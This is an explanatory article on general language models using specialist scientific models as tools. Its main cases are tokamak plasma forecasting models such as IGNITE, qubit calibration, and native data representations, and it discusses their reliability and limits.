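# Specialised scientific models as tools for general language models, with quantum computing and fusion as the main cases

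## Language models, specialist models and tool calls

Specialist scientific models are machine-learning systems that learn from one kind of scientific data, such as the sensor readings of a fusion experiment or the error signals of a quantum processor. Most of them take in and return numbers, and cannot hold a conversation. General language models, the technology behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can run these models as tools and put the output into ordinary language for scientists, but the calculation behind that output is in a form that neither people nor language models read well.

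### A question about a plasma

Suppose a physicist is preparing an experiment on DIII-D, a fusion device in San Diego, and plans to raise the heating power halfway through. She asks a language model whether the plasma will stay stable to the end. No text in its training data contains the answer, since the experiment has not happened yet. So the language model writes a short structured request that names a plasma-prediction program and lists the planned heating, gas flow and coil currents over time. The program returns thousands of predicted temperatures, densities and magnetic signals, covering each time slice of the experiment. The language model replies that the plasma should stay stable, with slightly stronger magnetic fluctuations after the heating power rises.

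This exchange is imaginary, but its components exist. *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (Steiner, Jalalvand and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses the planned settings of an experiment on the DIII-D tokamak to predict how it will unfold. In *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), language models had command-line access to the fusion simulation codes TORAX, TokaMaker and GPEC, with up to 1,000 steps and four hours for each research problem.

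The language model in the exchange is a *general model*, a large language model that learned mainly from human text, code and images and can work on many subjects. The plasma program is a *specialist model*. Both break their input into *tokens*, the units a model processes one by one. In text, a token is often a piece of a word. For example, one common method splits the city name "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den" (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*). In IGNITE, a token represents a patch of sensor data. Six magnetic sensors, each taking 500,000 readings a second, produce 150,000 readings in 50 milliseconds, which IGNITE turns into 192 tokens.

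A model converts each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents it. For IGNITE's magnetic data, each list has 256 numbers. Training sets these numbers and tends to give similar lists to inputs that play similar roles. A single number rarely corresponds to a recognisable physical property.

The structured request is a *tool call*. It makes other software run, and the result comes back to the general model as further input. A general model that chooses such actions and reads their results in a loop is an *agent*. *AI as a Research Assistant* (Joglekar, Travis and colleagues, 2026) describes this as "the same model in a loop". In the physicist's case, an agent might find a worrying signal in the first prediction, lower the heating, run the program again, and try a dozen variants before it replies.

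Some specialist models are *surrogates*, fast learned approximations of a slow physics simulation. The developer runs the simulation many times, trains a model on the pairs of inputs and outputs, and then uses the model where the simulation would take too long. General models can also build surrogates. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (2025) presents a system of language-model agents that sets up simulations, runs them and builds surrogates from the results. (Inertial fusion compresses a small amount of fuel very quickly instead of holding it in a magnetic field.) IGNITE is not a surrogate in this sense because it learned from measurements taken in about 8,600 experiments on DIII-D between 2018 and 2026.

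### What a tokamak does

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to be extremely hot for them to get close enough to fuse. *Tokamaks* (Thome, 2026) gives a target of about 15 kiloelectronvolts for a reactor, which is more than 150 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei. Its particles are electrically charged, so a magnetic field can keep them away from the reactor walls.

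A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that confines plasma with magnetic fields. According to the US Department of Energy's *DOE Explains...Tokamaks*, one field runs the long way around the ring and another runs the short way, and together they form a twisted field that confines the plasma. Part of the twist comes from a strong electric current in the plasma. Other coils shape the plasma and hold it in position.

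A single run of the machine, called a *discharge* or shot, lasts several seconds on DIII-D. Operators puff gas into a vacuum chamber, turn it into plasma with an electric field, and raise the plasma current to a plateau. They do most of their experiments there, then lower the current again. They control the plasma with *actuators*: beams of fast particles and microwaves that heat it, valves that add gas, and coils that adjust the magnetic field. They measure it with *diagnostics*. One DIII-D diagnostic scatters laser light off the electrons to find their temperature and density, and others record light from the plasma or changes in the magnetic field. Some diagnostics take a hundred readings a second and others about a million.

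The most useful plasmas do not stay stable on their own. Thome explains that stretching the plasma vertically leaves more room for fusion, but the stretched shape is unstable and needs active control. *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026) reports that problems can develop within a few thousandths of a second, which is far too fast for a human operator. The worst outcome is a disruption, in which the plasma abruptly loses its heat and then its current, putting stress on the machine's walls and structure. According to Thome, disruptions are minor on today's machines but become a problem as machines get larger.

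"Stable" can therefore mean several things. A plasma can drift up or down, develop a slowly growing magnetic disturbance, or disrupt altogether, and a program that predicts one of these may be no use for predicting the others. According to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026), most machine-learning tools in fusion have been stand-alone demonstrations with one job each, such as predicting the plasma's profile (how temperature or density varies from the centre to the edge) or suppressing one form of instability. The physicist's question was broader, so a person or a program has to decide which tool's output counts as an answer.

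### What a qubit does

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Its state is a combination of 0 and 1, usually written α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are complex numbers with |α|² + |β|² = 1. A measurement gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and destroys the combination. Quantum programs change α and β in a controlled way before the qubit is measured.

Qubits are fragile because the numbers α and β describing a qubit's state vary continuously, so even a small disturbance causes a small error. An ordinary bit has two well-separated states, and a small disturbance doesn't switch it from one to the other. Qubits also lose energy to their surroundings and fall from 1 to 0. Stray fields shift the relation between α and β, neighbouring qubits interfere with each other, and the control signals are never perfect.

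*Hardware calibration* deals mostly with the control signals. In a processor made of superconducting circuits, a microwave pulse of the right frequency, strength and length flips a qubit from 0 to 1. Manufacturing leaves small differences between qubits, so engineers have to find the right pulse for each. They prepare the qubit in 0, apply a pulse, measure, and repeat this a few hundred times before raising the strength and starting again. As the strength increases, the share of 1s rises and falls in a smooth wave, and its first peak marks the strength that gives a full flip.

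Small mistakes here matter more than they seem to. A pulse that overshoots the flip by 2 percent gives the wrong result with probability sin²(0.01π), or about 0.1 percent. Ten such pulses in a row overshoot by ten times the angle, and the probability of a wrong result becomes sin²(0.1π), nearly 10 percent. The properties of the circuits also drift over hours and days, so engineers have to repeat the procedure. (The word has a second, unrelated use: a model has *calibrated confidence* if its stated probabilities match how often it is right.)

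Even a well-calibrated quantum processor makes errors. Quantum error correction spreads the protected data over many qubits and runs parity checks on them. The pattern of results, called the *syndrome*, shows that errors occurred without revealing the data. A program called a *decoder* infers the correction from the syndrome.

### Simulation codes, learned specialists and fine-tuned models

Three quite different programs could have stood behind the reply to the physicist, and people call all of them "the model".

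**A simulation code** solves equations that people wrote down, and an expert can find the physical assumptions stated in the code. This is a more important difference from a trained network than repeatability. A simulation code gives the same output for the same input, if any random numbers start from a fixed seed, but a trained network can be just as repeatable.

Those assumptions can be wrong or incomplete. Geng and colleagues give an example in which different models of heat and particle transport predict different fusion power for the same reactor under the same operating conditions. The predictions cannot all be right, even if every calculation is done correctly.

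A code can also solve the right equations on too coarse a grid. Joglekar and colleagues simulated two streams of charged particles passing through each other, a textbook problem much simpler than a tokamak. With 512 grid points, the simulation got the early growth of the instability almost exactly right but lost the large vortex that should persist afterwards, so a physicist who checked only the growth rate would have missed the error. They needed 2,048 points to preserve a single vortex.

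*FUSION* (2026), which despite its name concerns nuclear-physics codes and not plasmas, warns about general assistants that fill in a code's input from memory. If they get a convention wrong, such as a unit or a sign, the code still produces a number, which can look plausible, and nothing in the output reveals the mistake. One remedy is to give the general model the manual. *Autonomous Quantum Simulation through Large Language Model Agents* (2026) does this for tensor networks, a compact way to represent many interacting quantum particles on an ordinary computer, because language models' training data contains little about the method. A separate agent in the system checks the results for numerical artefacts and physical inconsistencies.

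**A learned specialist** has no such equations to inspect, unless its developers built some in. Training adjusted its many internal settings until its outputs matched the data. It can therefore pick up patterns that nobody has managed to write down, and it runs fast. But its accuracy depends on the data, and its *validity range*, the conditions under which someone has established that accuracy, may be narrower than the range of inputs it accepts.

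Steiner and colleagues wanted to train IGNITE on successful runs, so they removed disrupted discharges, which they identified by a poor match between the planned and actual plasma current. This is sensible for a model of normal operation, but it gave IGNITE little opportunity to learn what a collapsing plasma looks like. If a physicist asks about stability, IGNITE may well continue a discharge that is about to disrupt as if it were healthy, and the physicist would see smooth curves and a reassuring answer.

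Another limit is that IGNITE needs one second of real measurements to predict what follows. A planned discharge has no measurements yet, so someone has to use those from an earlier discharge, and the forecast then depends on how similar the two discharges are. If an agent chooses the earlier discharge without reporting it, the physicist has no reason to ask about the choice.

A surrogate inherits the errors of the simulation it imitates and adds its own approximation errors. Close agreement between the two does not show that the simulation is accurate.

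**A fine-tuned general model** is a language model whose developers continued its training on a field's papers, manuals or logs. A model fine-tuned on plasma physics writes more like a plasma physicist and recalls more of the field's literature, but this training doesn't give it access to the state of a particular plasma. If asked about tomorrow's discharge, it can describe the usual causes of instability at the planned heating power. It can also produce a specific forecast without doing any calculation, and that forecast may read as well as the description.

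Much the same is true of a general model that looks up text instead of training on it. *Towards LLMs as Operational Copilots for Fusion Reactors*, by Mehta, Abbate and colleagues, describes an assistant that retrieves passages from operators' written logs at the DIII-D and Alcator C-Mod tokamaks. A physicist can learn from these logs that somebody tried a similar discharge and what the operator thought of it. This evidence is useful, but it is limited to what operators noticed and recorded about past plasmas.

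Real systems mix these programs, and *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (US National Academies, 2025) recommends combining learned models with traditional codes. Knowing which kind of program did what still helps the user work out where to look for a mistake. The general model can also spoil a correct result by choosing the wrong tool or reading the wrong output. Joglekar and colleagues report a case of "right code, wrong array" from their own agent-assisted work. An analysis used a thinned-out copy of the simulation data, which made every run seem to freeze at about the same time, and the freeze had a plausible physical explanation. No automatic test caught the error, but a person did by recognising the timescale.

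### Reliability, grounds and checks

Someone who gets an answer by this route has three questions to ask about it.

- **Is the answer reliable?** This concerns the whole chain: whether the specialist is accurate for this kind of discharge, whether the general model gave it the right input, and whether the sentence at the end matches the numbers.
- **Can anyone understand its grounds?** Ho (2026), in *Building an AI Polymath*, describes specialised scientific models as usually "isolated black boxes". A general model can always supply an explanation in words, but it may have seen only the specialist's output, and then its explanation is a guess about how the specialist got there.
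- **Can anyone check it?** The physicist could run a slower simulation, compare the forecast with similar past discharges, or carry out the experiment and see. These checks differ a good deal in cost, and the last one comes too late if the point of asking was to protect the machine.

Engineers may have good statistical reasons to trust a specialist model whose workings nobody can follow, and even a transparent simulation code can be wrong about the plasma. Traditional simulation has established procedures for testing codes and stating how uncertain their predictions are. The National Academies concluded in 2025 that no equivalent methods exist for foundation models, which are large models trained on broad collections of data and then adapted to many tasks.

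## Why some scientific data need their own representation

Training a specialist model such as IGNITE takes records of thousands of experiments. People and language models find different things hard, which weakens the common argument that specialist models are needed because the data are too far from human perception for a general model to read.

### Distance from human perception

Data can be far from human perception in at least five ways, and a dataset can have some of them without the others.

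- The data have many dimensions. A flat picture shows two, and colour or motion adds one or two more. A record of forty sensors that vary together loses something on any screen.
- Events happen too fast or too slowly. This is the easiest difference to repair, because software can slow a recording down or speed it up.
- No human sense responds to the quantity. An instrument can assign colours to a magnetic field, but the colours are a convention that the viewer has to learn.
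- A picture hides a symmetry, so that two descriptions look different and mean the same thing. Crystallographers can describe one crystal by many different repeating blocks, and each choice gives a different list of atom positions.
- The meaning depends on exact values. A photograph survives a small error in every pixel, but sickle cell disease comes from one changed amino acid out of 146 in a chain of haemoglobin.

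A protein sequence seems close to perception on most of these counts. A person can read it aloud as a string of letters from an alphabet of twenty, with one letter for each amino acid in the chain. But nobody can tell what the protein does by looking at the sequence, because the chain folds so that amino acids hundreds of places apart end up touching, and the sequence doesn't show which ones. So the test has to cover the folded molecule as well as its sequence.

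A person can recognise a spiral galaxy in a telescope image at a glance, but some of the signals astronomers look for are too small to see. When a planet the size of the Earth passes in front of a star like the Sun, it dims the star by about 0.01 percent. An ordinary screen has 256 levels of brightness, each about 0.4 percent of the full range, so no one could see the dimming on it, even though it is present in the pixel values.

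A spectrogram makes a fast signal visible by plotting time on one axis, frequency on the other, and strength as brightness. A vibration of 20,000 cycles a second appears as a bright line. Fusion physicists use spectrograms to find magnetic disturbances, but the usual plot leaves out phase, the point each wave has reached in its cycle. Physicists compare the phase at sensors around the ring to work out how many times a disturbance repeats around it, so they can't get that number from a single spectrogram.

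The quantum state of a large processor has all five properties, though, as the next part explains, nobody ever has to read one.

People's ability to read data is limited by their senses and short memory, while a language model's is limited by how its *tokeniser* (the program that cuts input into tokens) divides the data, how long the result is, and what the training data contained. Most people can't follow a page of vector calculus, but a language model handles it well. A language model can also take in the letters of a protein sequence without any conversion, yet it still does badly on them. An argument for specialist models therefore has to be based on the limits of language models, and human perception is only a rough guide to those.

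### What fifty qubits produce

One qubit has two amplitudes, α and β. Two qubits have four, one for each of the results 00, 01, 10 and 11. Every further qubit doubles the number, so the state of n qubits has 2ⁿ complex amplitudes. At 16 bytes each (eight for the real part and eight for the imaginary part), 30 qubits need 17 gigabytes, which fits in a good laptop. For 50 qubits the sum is

2⁵⁰ × 16 bytes ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵ × 16 bytes ≈ 18 petabytes.

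Ho compares the 50-qubit state with the Pile, an 886-gigabyte text file that developers have used to train many language models. The state would take up about 20,000 times as much storage.

The size of a full quantum state doesn't prove that language models can't read quantum data or that a specialist model has to, because nobody ever has the 18 petabytes of amplitudes. A measurement returns one bit per qubit and destroys the state, so one run on 50 qubits gives 50 zeros and ones. A million runs, each starting from a fresh copy of the state, give 50 million bits, or about 6 megabytes. Some states also don't need the full list of amplitudes. Fifty qubits that have never interacted need only 100, two for each qubit, and tensor networks can compactly describe many states that fall between these and the states that need the full list.

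Measurement records are hard to read for a different reason. If a quantum state spreads its probability over most of the 10¹⁵ possible bit strings, a million runs will hardly ever give the same string twice. Counting how often each string appears is therefore useless, and the information lies instead in relations between the bits.

A 50-qubit state can combine "all zeros" and "all ones" in equal parts. In an ordinary measurement, every run gives 50 zeros or 50 ones, so the pattern is obvious. Applying a standard operation, the Hadamard gate, to each qubit before measuring makes every run look like 50 coin tosses, except that the number of ones is always even. If the original state had a minus sign between its two parts, the number would always be odd. Printed as grids of black and white squares, the results from both states look like noise, and any 49 of the 50 bits are random. Errors weaken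 the pattern quickly. If the readout gets 1 percent of the bits wrong, the first state gives an even number of ones in only about 68 percent of runs.

The meaning of a file of measured bits also depends on which gates came before the measurement. Ho makes a similar point about scientific data in general, and suggests giving a model the instrument's specifications and calibration procedures as tokens alongside the readings.

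### The argument for native representations

The case for training on such data directly rests on three premises:

1. The answer depends on structure that text and pictures leave out, or that takes too much text to write down.
2. A model can learn this structure if it trains on the data's native form.
3. General models have seen little such data.

If all three hold, a model with a *native representation*, meaning an input format and encoding designed for the data rather than for human readers, should do better. It does not follow that this has to be a separate model.

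The most direct test of what text leaves out comes from proteins, molecules and crystals rather than fusion or quantum computing. *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SciReasoner, a version of the open language model Qwen with extra tokens for physical structure. Separate programs first turn each object into a string. For proteins, Foldseek uses letters to describe the local shape of the chain, and a run of Vs can mark a helix. For crystals, the SLICES format records the atoms, the bonds between them and the crystal's overall symmetry.

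When the team removed the structural information, performance fell in all three fields. In one case, SciReasoner estimated the width of the pores in a metal-organic framework, a type of porous crystal. Without structural tokens, it relied on the chemical composition and overestimated the width nearly tenfold, whereas with them it came close to the true value. The drop probably overstates the disadvantage of a good text-only model, because a model that has learned to depend on structural tokens may perform worse without them than one that never had them.

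These structural strings are also text, but the Foldseek string keeps much of the fold that the usual protein sequence leaves out. So the premise is true of particular notations, and some fields have found better ones. Length is a separate problem. IGNITE turns 150,000 magnetic readings into 192 tokens, while writing them as decimal numbers would take several hundred thousand tokens.

Tang and colleagues used the Gene Ontology to test whether a model can learn the structure from the native form. The Gene Ontology is a standard catalogue of labels for what a protein does, which process it serves and where in the cell it works. The score combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels that the method finds, and a perfect score is 1.

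| Method | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SciReasoner | Language model with structural tokens | 0.59 |
| BLAST | Copies labels from proteins with similar sequences | 0.55 |
| Foldseek | Copies labels from proteins with similar shapes | 0.54 |
| ESM2 | Specialist trained on protein sequences | 0.53 |
| SaProt | Specialist trained on sequences and structures | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | General model | 0.35 |
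| GPT-5.5 | General model | 0.31 |

The general models are far behind the two specialist models, as the argument implies. But BLAST, a search program from 1990, did better than both specialist models. A general model that ran BLAST and passed on the answer would close most of the gap without any learned representation.

Learning is useful when there is no similar example to copy from. On proteins that shared at most 30 percent of their sequence with any training example, SciReasoner scored 0.55 at predicting where in the cell a protein is found, against 0.42 for ESM2 and 0.34 for BLAST. The researchers had removed close relatives of the test proteins from the main training data, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the result. In the three DNA-binding proteins they examined, SciReasoner gave most weight to the parts that touch the DNA. This is consistent with learning rather than memorisation,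 though three proteins are a small sample.

A related dispute is whether networks need symmetry built in. Rotating a molecule changes its coordinates but not its energy. Developers can build this fact into a network's design or try to teach it through examples. Ho writes that recent large-scale training suggests enough data can make building it in unnecessary. This matters for general models because their designs don't include such physics. A well-chosen text string can also avoid the problem, since a list of a crystal's bonds stays the same however the crystal is turned.

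The claim that general models have seen little scientific data is the least secure of the three, because developers can train them on more. It is also truer of some fields than others. Ho describes scientific data as scattered across idiosyncratic formats and needing expert knowledge to prepare. Chemistry is better off, because chemists have long written molecules as short strings. Tang and colleagues asked models to work out which starting materials would produce a given molecule. Claude Opus 4.7, a general model from Anthropic, got 48 percent exactly right after five worked examples. The specialist RSGPT got 63 percent and SciReasoner 72 percent. The general model was well behind, but not hopeless as on the protein labels. Newer general models have been released since this comparison, including GPT-6 Astra, which replaced GPT-5.5.

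### Writing code instead of reading data

A general model may not need to read the raw data. In the 50-qubit example, one line of code can count the ones in each run and check whether the total is even, and it processes a million runs in seconds. Code can recover the phases that a spectrogram leaves out just as easily. Much of experimental physics consists of calculations like these, so the objection applies widely.

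The objection fails where nobody knows what to calculate. No formula predicts a protein's function from its sequence, or reliably predicts the time of a tokamak's next disruption from its sensor readings. A general model can write code that trains a network on past examples, but that network is itself a specialist model, like the surrogates that inertial-fusion agents build. The objection is therefore a stronger reason to think that people need not build every specialist model than to think that scientists can do without them.

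### Grad's conjecture

Some important problems in fusion involve no measurements, and general models have recently done very well on one of them. In a plasma at rest, the magnetic force has to balance the pressure at every point:

(∇ × **B**) × **B** = ∇p,  ∇ · **B** = 0

Here **B** is the magnetic field and p is the pressure. The second equation means that field lines never begin or end. The force on the left of the first equation is always at right angles to the field, so the pressure cannot change along a field line, and each line stays on a surface of constant pressure. A fusion device needs these surfaces to form nested doughnuts, with the highest pressure in the innermost one.

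A tokamak is nearly the same all the way round, which makes such surfaces easier to find. A stellarator, another kind of magnetic fusion device, uses a strongly asymmetric shape to produce its twisted field. In 1967 the mathematician Harold Grad conjectured that smooth solutions with varying pressure do not exist without some symmetry, which posed a problem for stellarator designers.

Gómez-Serrano, Liehr and Taylor refuted Grad's conjecture in September 2026 (*Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture*). They planned the proof in detail, and GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 filled in technical details and wrote a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The field in their solutions drops to zero along the centre line of the doughnut, unlike the field in a working device.

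The same month, Landreman (2026), in *Analytic toroidal 3D MHD equilibria and steady Euler flows with invariant surfaces*, gave explicit formulas without this drawback. GPT-6 Astra Pro found the solutions, and Landreman confirmed every equation by hand. One family starts from a known symmetric field. A point moving along one of its field lines behaves like a set of weights on springs:

ẍ = −x,  ÿ = −y,  z̈ = −4z

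where the dots stand for rates of change along the line. Now stretch the doughnut in the x direction by √(1+ε) and shrink it in the y direction by √(1−ε), for some ε between 0 and 1. Multiplying x by a constant does not affect the equation ẍ = −x, and the same goes for y. The stretched field lines therefore obey the same three equations, and these are enough to guarantee that some pressure balances the magnetic force. The doughnut is no longer round, so the symmetry that Grad thought necessary is gone.

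The 59-year-old conjecture was disproved in September, before *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's new model on 13 October. A week after the announcement, a TechRadar headline wrongly credited the model with disproving it in a few hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *'It's over, AI won'*). Gemini 4 helped extend the result, as *Analytic non-axisymmetric 3D MHD equilibria without stellarator symmetry* (2026) describes. The researchers gave a small team of Gemini agents Landreman's paper and a list of its open questions. Landreman's solutions look the same after a half-turn about a horizontal axis, and within hours the agents had found promising candidates without that symmetry. The researchers chose the problem, steered the agents and re-derived every result. In November, *Non-axisymmetric MHD equilibria with an arbitrary number of field periods* (2026) extended the work from fields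 that repeat twice around the ring, as Landreman's do, to fields that repeat three or more times.

This was a success in fusion physics for general models working without a specialist model. But the results were formulas short enough to write in a few lines, which anyone with the training could check by substitution, and the work involved no sensor readings. A plasma in perfect force balance can also be unstable, like a pencil on its point, so physicists can't use the formulas to predict whether a discharge will last. Landreman expects them to be useful for testing simulation codes, where exact answers are hard to find.

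Quantum computing has a similar divide between symbolic objects and measurement data. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes teams of agents that improve quantum algorithms, including ones for modelling fusion. Algorithms are symbolic objects, but diagnosing a fault on a particular processor requires reading its measurement records.

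### Whether to absorb the specialist

If general models lack scientific data, their developers could add some. *SciReasoner* (2025), the paper on the model's first version, describes training one language model on ordinary text together with DNA, RNA and protein sequences, molecular strings and descriptions of materials. Intern-S1, another model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also adds scientific data to a general model's training. This approach keeps the native representation but uses no separate scientific model.

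Tang and colleagues report that the 2026 version beat all earlier methods on 67 of 86 benchmarks. It also avoids a handover, because the same model reads the structure and writes the explanation, and it can cite a particular stretch of the protein as evidence. These results only partly support absorption. The later training stage still used specialists, starting with separate experts for each field and merging them afterwards. The benchmarks also cover scientific tasks, so they don't measure how well the merged model still writes software or plans an experiment.

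The strongest reason to expect more from absorption would be that knowledge carries over between fields. Ho reports some evidence of this from fluid dynamics, where training first on biological fluids or ocean simulations improved a model's later work on aerodynamics or astrophysics. But those subjects share much of their mathematics. It is much less clear whether training on plasma readings would improve a model's chemistry or harm its English.

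In *Gemini for Science*, Google expects future breakthroughs to come from general agents and not from "narrow, specialized models". An agent that runs specialists as tools would fit that prediction as well as a general model that absorbs them, and the announcement itself offers agents a set of added science skills. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026), who leads AI for Science at Google DeepMind, calls AI the newest in a long line of instruments that extend perception. Tang and colleagues object that agents can go no deeper than the models they run. That is true, but it is as much a reason to build better specialists as to merge them into one model.

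Some reasons for keeping specialist models separate are unrelated to representation. When a laboratory replaces a sensor, retraining a small model takes far less computation than retraining a general one. A separate model can also stay fixed while engineers test it, even if the general model changes every few months. And it can be fast enough to react to a plasma instability, which may develop in less time than a large language model takes to generate a sentence.

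Absorbing fusion data into a general language model would also require an extra first step. SciReasoner could use strings that chemists, biologists and materials scientists had already devised for molecules, proteins and crystals. Plasma physicists have no such notation for tokamak readings, so the developers of plasma models have to learn one from the data.

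## Learned representations of fusion plasmas

A notation for tokamak readings has to cover instruments that measure different quantities at very different rates. One instrument on the DIII-D tokamak measures the temperature and rotation of the plasma's ions at 48 places, a hundred times a second. A laser instrument that measures density takes 1.3 million readings a second. In 50 milliseconds, the ion instrument produces five readings per channel and the laser instrument produces 65,000.

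Many readings are also missing. *FusionMAE* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists how often each instrument on HL-3, a tokamak in Chengdu, gave valid data. The plasma current was available for every discharge, but the electron density for only 64 percent and the electron temperature for 57 percent. A model that needed complete records would lose at least 43 percent of the discharges.

Nothing solid survives in the hot core of a fusion plasma, so physicists infer the plasma's state from measurements taken outside it. To find its shape, for example, they measure the magnetic field near the wall and run a program such as EFIT, which looks for a plasma in force balance that would produce those readings. Some of the 88 signals in the HL-3 dataset are EFIT results, so a model trained on the dataset also learns EFIT's errors.

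### How IGNITE predicts a discharge

IGNITE, which Steiner and colleagues presented in October 2026, splits a discharge into 50-millisecond windows and uses a separate tokeniser for each kind of signal. The tokenisers for slow instruments work directly on the readings, while those for the fastest instruments first compute a spectrogram.

IGNITE uses far fewer tokens than a language model would need to read the same measurements as text. One instrument on DIII-D measures electron temperature from the microwaves the electrons emit. Each of its 48 channels takes 500,000 readings a second, or 25,000 per window of a twentieth of a second. At about four text tokens per number, a language model would need 100,000 tokens to read one channel for one window, and 4.8 million to read all 48. IGNITE uses 192 tokens for all 48 channels together.

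Each channel's spectrogram has 512 frequencies and 98 time steps, so squares of 16 by 16 fit 32 times along the frequency axis and 6 times along the time axis. The tokeniser stacks the squares at the same position in all 48 channels and turns each stack into one token, which gives 32 × 6 = 192 tokens.

The comparison with text is inexact because these tokens do not preserve the readings. IGNITE's spectrograms keep the strength of each frequency but drop its phase. The next step, *quantisation*, loses more detail. The tokeniser reduces each token to a short list of numbers and rounds each number to one of a few permitted levels. Five numbers with eight levels each, for example, would allow 8⁵ = 32,768 codes. If the numbers for two plasmas round to the same levels, the plasmas get the same code, and the later stages of the model cannot distinguish them.

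Rounding is useful because it turns a discharge into a sequence of codes from a fixed vocabulary, much like text. Steiner and colleagues call the second part of IGNITE a "language model over plasma-state tokens". In *PanoMHD*, Noh, Heo and colleagues (2026) use codes for a similar model and explain that predicting spectrogram values directly often gives blurry results. If a vibration might start at either 18 or 22 kilohertz, the safest numerical guess is a faint line at both, which matches neither outcome. A model that chooses between codes can predict a single frequency instead.

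In the first of two training stages, the tokenisers learn to compress and reconstruct single windows. The second stage freezes them and trains another network on runs of 100 windows. Training hides a random share of the codes, sometimes a whole window, and the network learns to fill the gaps from other instruments in the same window and from earlier windows, but never from later ones. The network also receives the actuator settings averaged over each window, so it cannot distinguish a heating beam that switches on and off within 50 milliseconds from a steady beam at lower power.

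To predict a discharge, IGNITE starts from one second of real measurements, divided into 20 windows, and the actuator settings for the whole run. The next window begins empty. The network fills in the codes to which it gives the highest probability, then uses them to choose more until the window is complete. Each completed window becomes part of the input for the next, so an early mistake can grow over the 80 windows that make up the remaining four seconds of a five-second stretch.

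### The evidence for IGNITE

IGNITE's training and test discharges amount to roughly 12 hours of plasma. Steiner and colleagues adapted its design from Genie, which generates interactive video scenes and was trained on about 30,000 hours of selected clips. When they trained IGNITE on only 1,000 discharges, it overfitted. After 12 to 15 passes through the data, its errors on unseen discharges began to rise while its errors on the training discharges kept falling. Standard remedies slowed the overfitting but didn't prevent it. With the full dataset, IGNITE did better on unseen discharges even early in training.

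The paper shows a full forecast for only one held-out discharge, number 190735. IGNITE's forecast followed the discharge's broad course across several instruments but was less accurate on fine structure in the spectrograms, especially at high frequencies. The team calls the accuracy satisfying, which may be fair for this discharge, but one example cannot establish how often IGNITE does as well. The team leaves physics-based evaluation to future work.

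A physicist planning an experiment has a harder question: what would happen if she changed the heating? In the example, IGNITE received the settings of a discharge that had already taken place. Control programs on DIII-D can adjust the heating beams in response to the plasma, so recorded settings may contain clues about how the plasma behaved. For example, if a program cuts the beam power at three seconds because the pressure is too high, a model can infer the high pressure from the cut. Settings invented for a new experiment contain no such clue. Steiner and colleagues state that they do not claim physically valid predictions for altered settings.

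### Disruptions missing from the training data

To remove disrupted discharges, the team dropped every discharge whose planned and actual plasma currents had a correlation below 0.8. A disruption near the end of a discharge, when operators were already lowering the current, would change the correlation less, so the filter may have missed a few of these.

Apart from such leftovers, the instabilities in the training data come from plasmas that did not disrupt. In these plasmas, a magnetic disturbance grows for a while and the discharge continues, so IGNITE cannot have learned which warning signs come before a disruption. Its prediction of a steady current for the physicist's plan would therefore be very little evidence that the plan is safe. The forecast could still help her compare two plans that she has other reasons to think are safe.

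More training on the same data would not fix this. The team would have to put the disrupted discharges back into the training data and then test whether IGNITE predicts the collapse before it starts.

### Four other plasma models

Other teams use different encodings. *TokaMind* (Boschi, Ordonez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for MAST, a British tokamak that ran until 2013. FusionMAE comes from the team at HL-3, and PanoMHD uses data from KSTAR in South Korea. *SpectralTF-MAE* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covers EAST, a tokamak in Hefei, China. The data amounts in the table include each team's test data.

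| Model | Data | What it encodes | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGNITE | 8,600 discharges | 50 ms windows from many instruments | The rest of the discharge |
| TokaMind | 11,573 discharges | Short stretches of sensor signals and actuator settings | Plasma shape and field now, or signals up to 100 ms ahead |
| FusionMAE | 2,445 discharges | 10 ms of 88 signals | Missing signals in the same 10 ms |
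| PanoMHD | 978 discharges | 50 ms windows of magnetic signals, settings and two measures of performance | The next 50 ms |
| SpectralTF-MAE | 15,303 pairs of spectra | Spectra from two instruments | Temperature, density, or one spectrum from the other |

TokaMind shows that a plasma model can work without learning its signal encoding from data. It uses the discrete cosine transform, a fixed formula also used in JPEG image compression, to rewrite a stretch of signal as a sum of waves, and keeps the waves that usually carry the most energy. When Boschi and colleagues trained versions with fixed and learned encodings from scratch, the learned encoding produced errors about 5 percent higher on magnetic and shape tasks. They expect learned encodings to improve with more tuning, and they didn't compare the two on the harder tasks. Still, most of what TokaMind learns about plasmas seems to be in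 the network that comes after the encoding.

FusionMAE turns 880 readings (88 signals at ten moments) into an embedding of 256 numbers. The team trains the model by hiding a quarter of the signals and having it restore them. The restored signals have an average correlation of 96.7 percent with the real ones, and the team suggests using them as a backup when an instrument fails. But 41 of the 88 signals come from magnetic sensors around the same plasma, and each of these is fairly easy to guess from its neighbours. The team gives the strength of a magnetic instability as an example of a signal that the model restores less well, and this signal matters more for the physicist's question. Errors also rise steeply once more than half the signals are missing.

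A restored temperature is an estimate based on past plasmas. It is least reliable when the present plasma behaves differently from them, which is also when operators most need a measurement.

Yang and colleagues also used FusionMAE's embedding to predict disruptions. They trained another network to recognise the last 50 milliseconds before a disruption, and it did at least as well with the embedding as with the raw signals. It was also more robust with the embedding when they replaced some signals with noise. This shows that a compressed description of a plasma can keep some of the warning signs of a disruption, although FusionMAE is not a forecaster like IGNITE.

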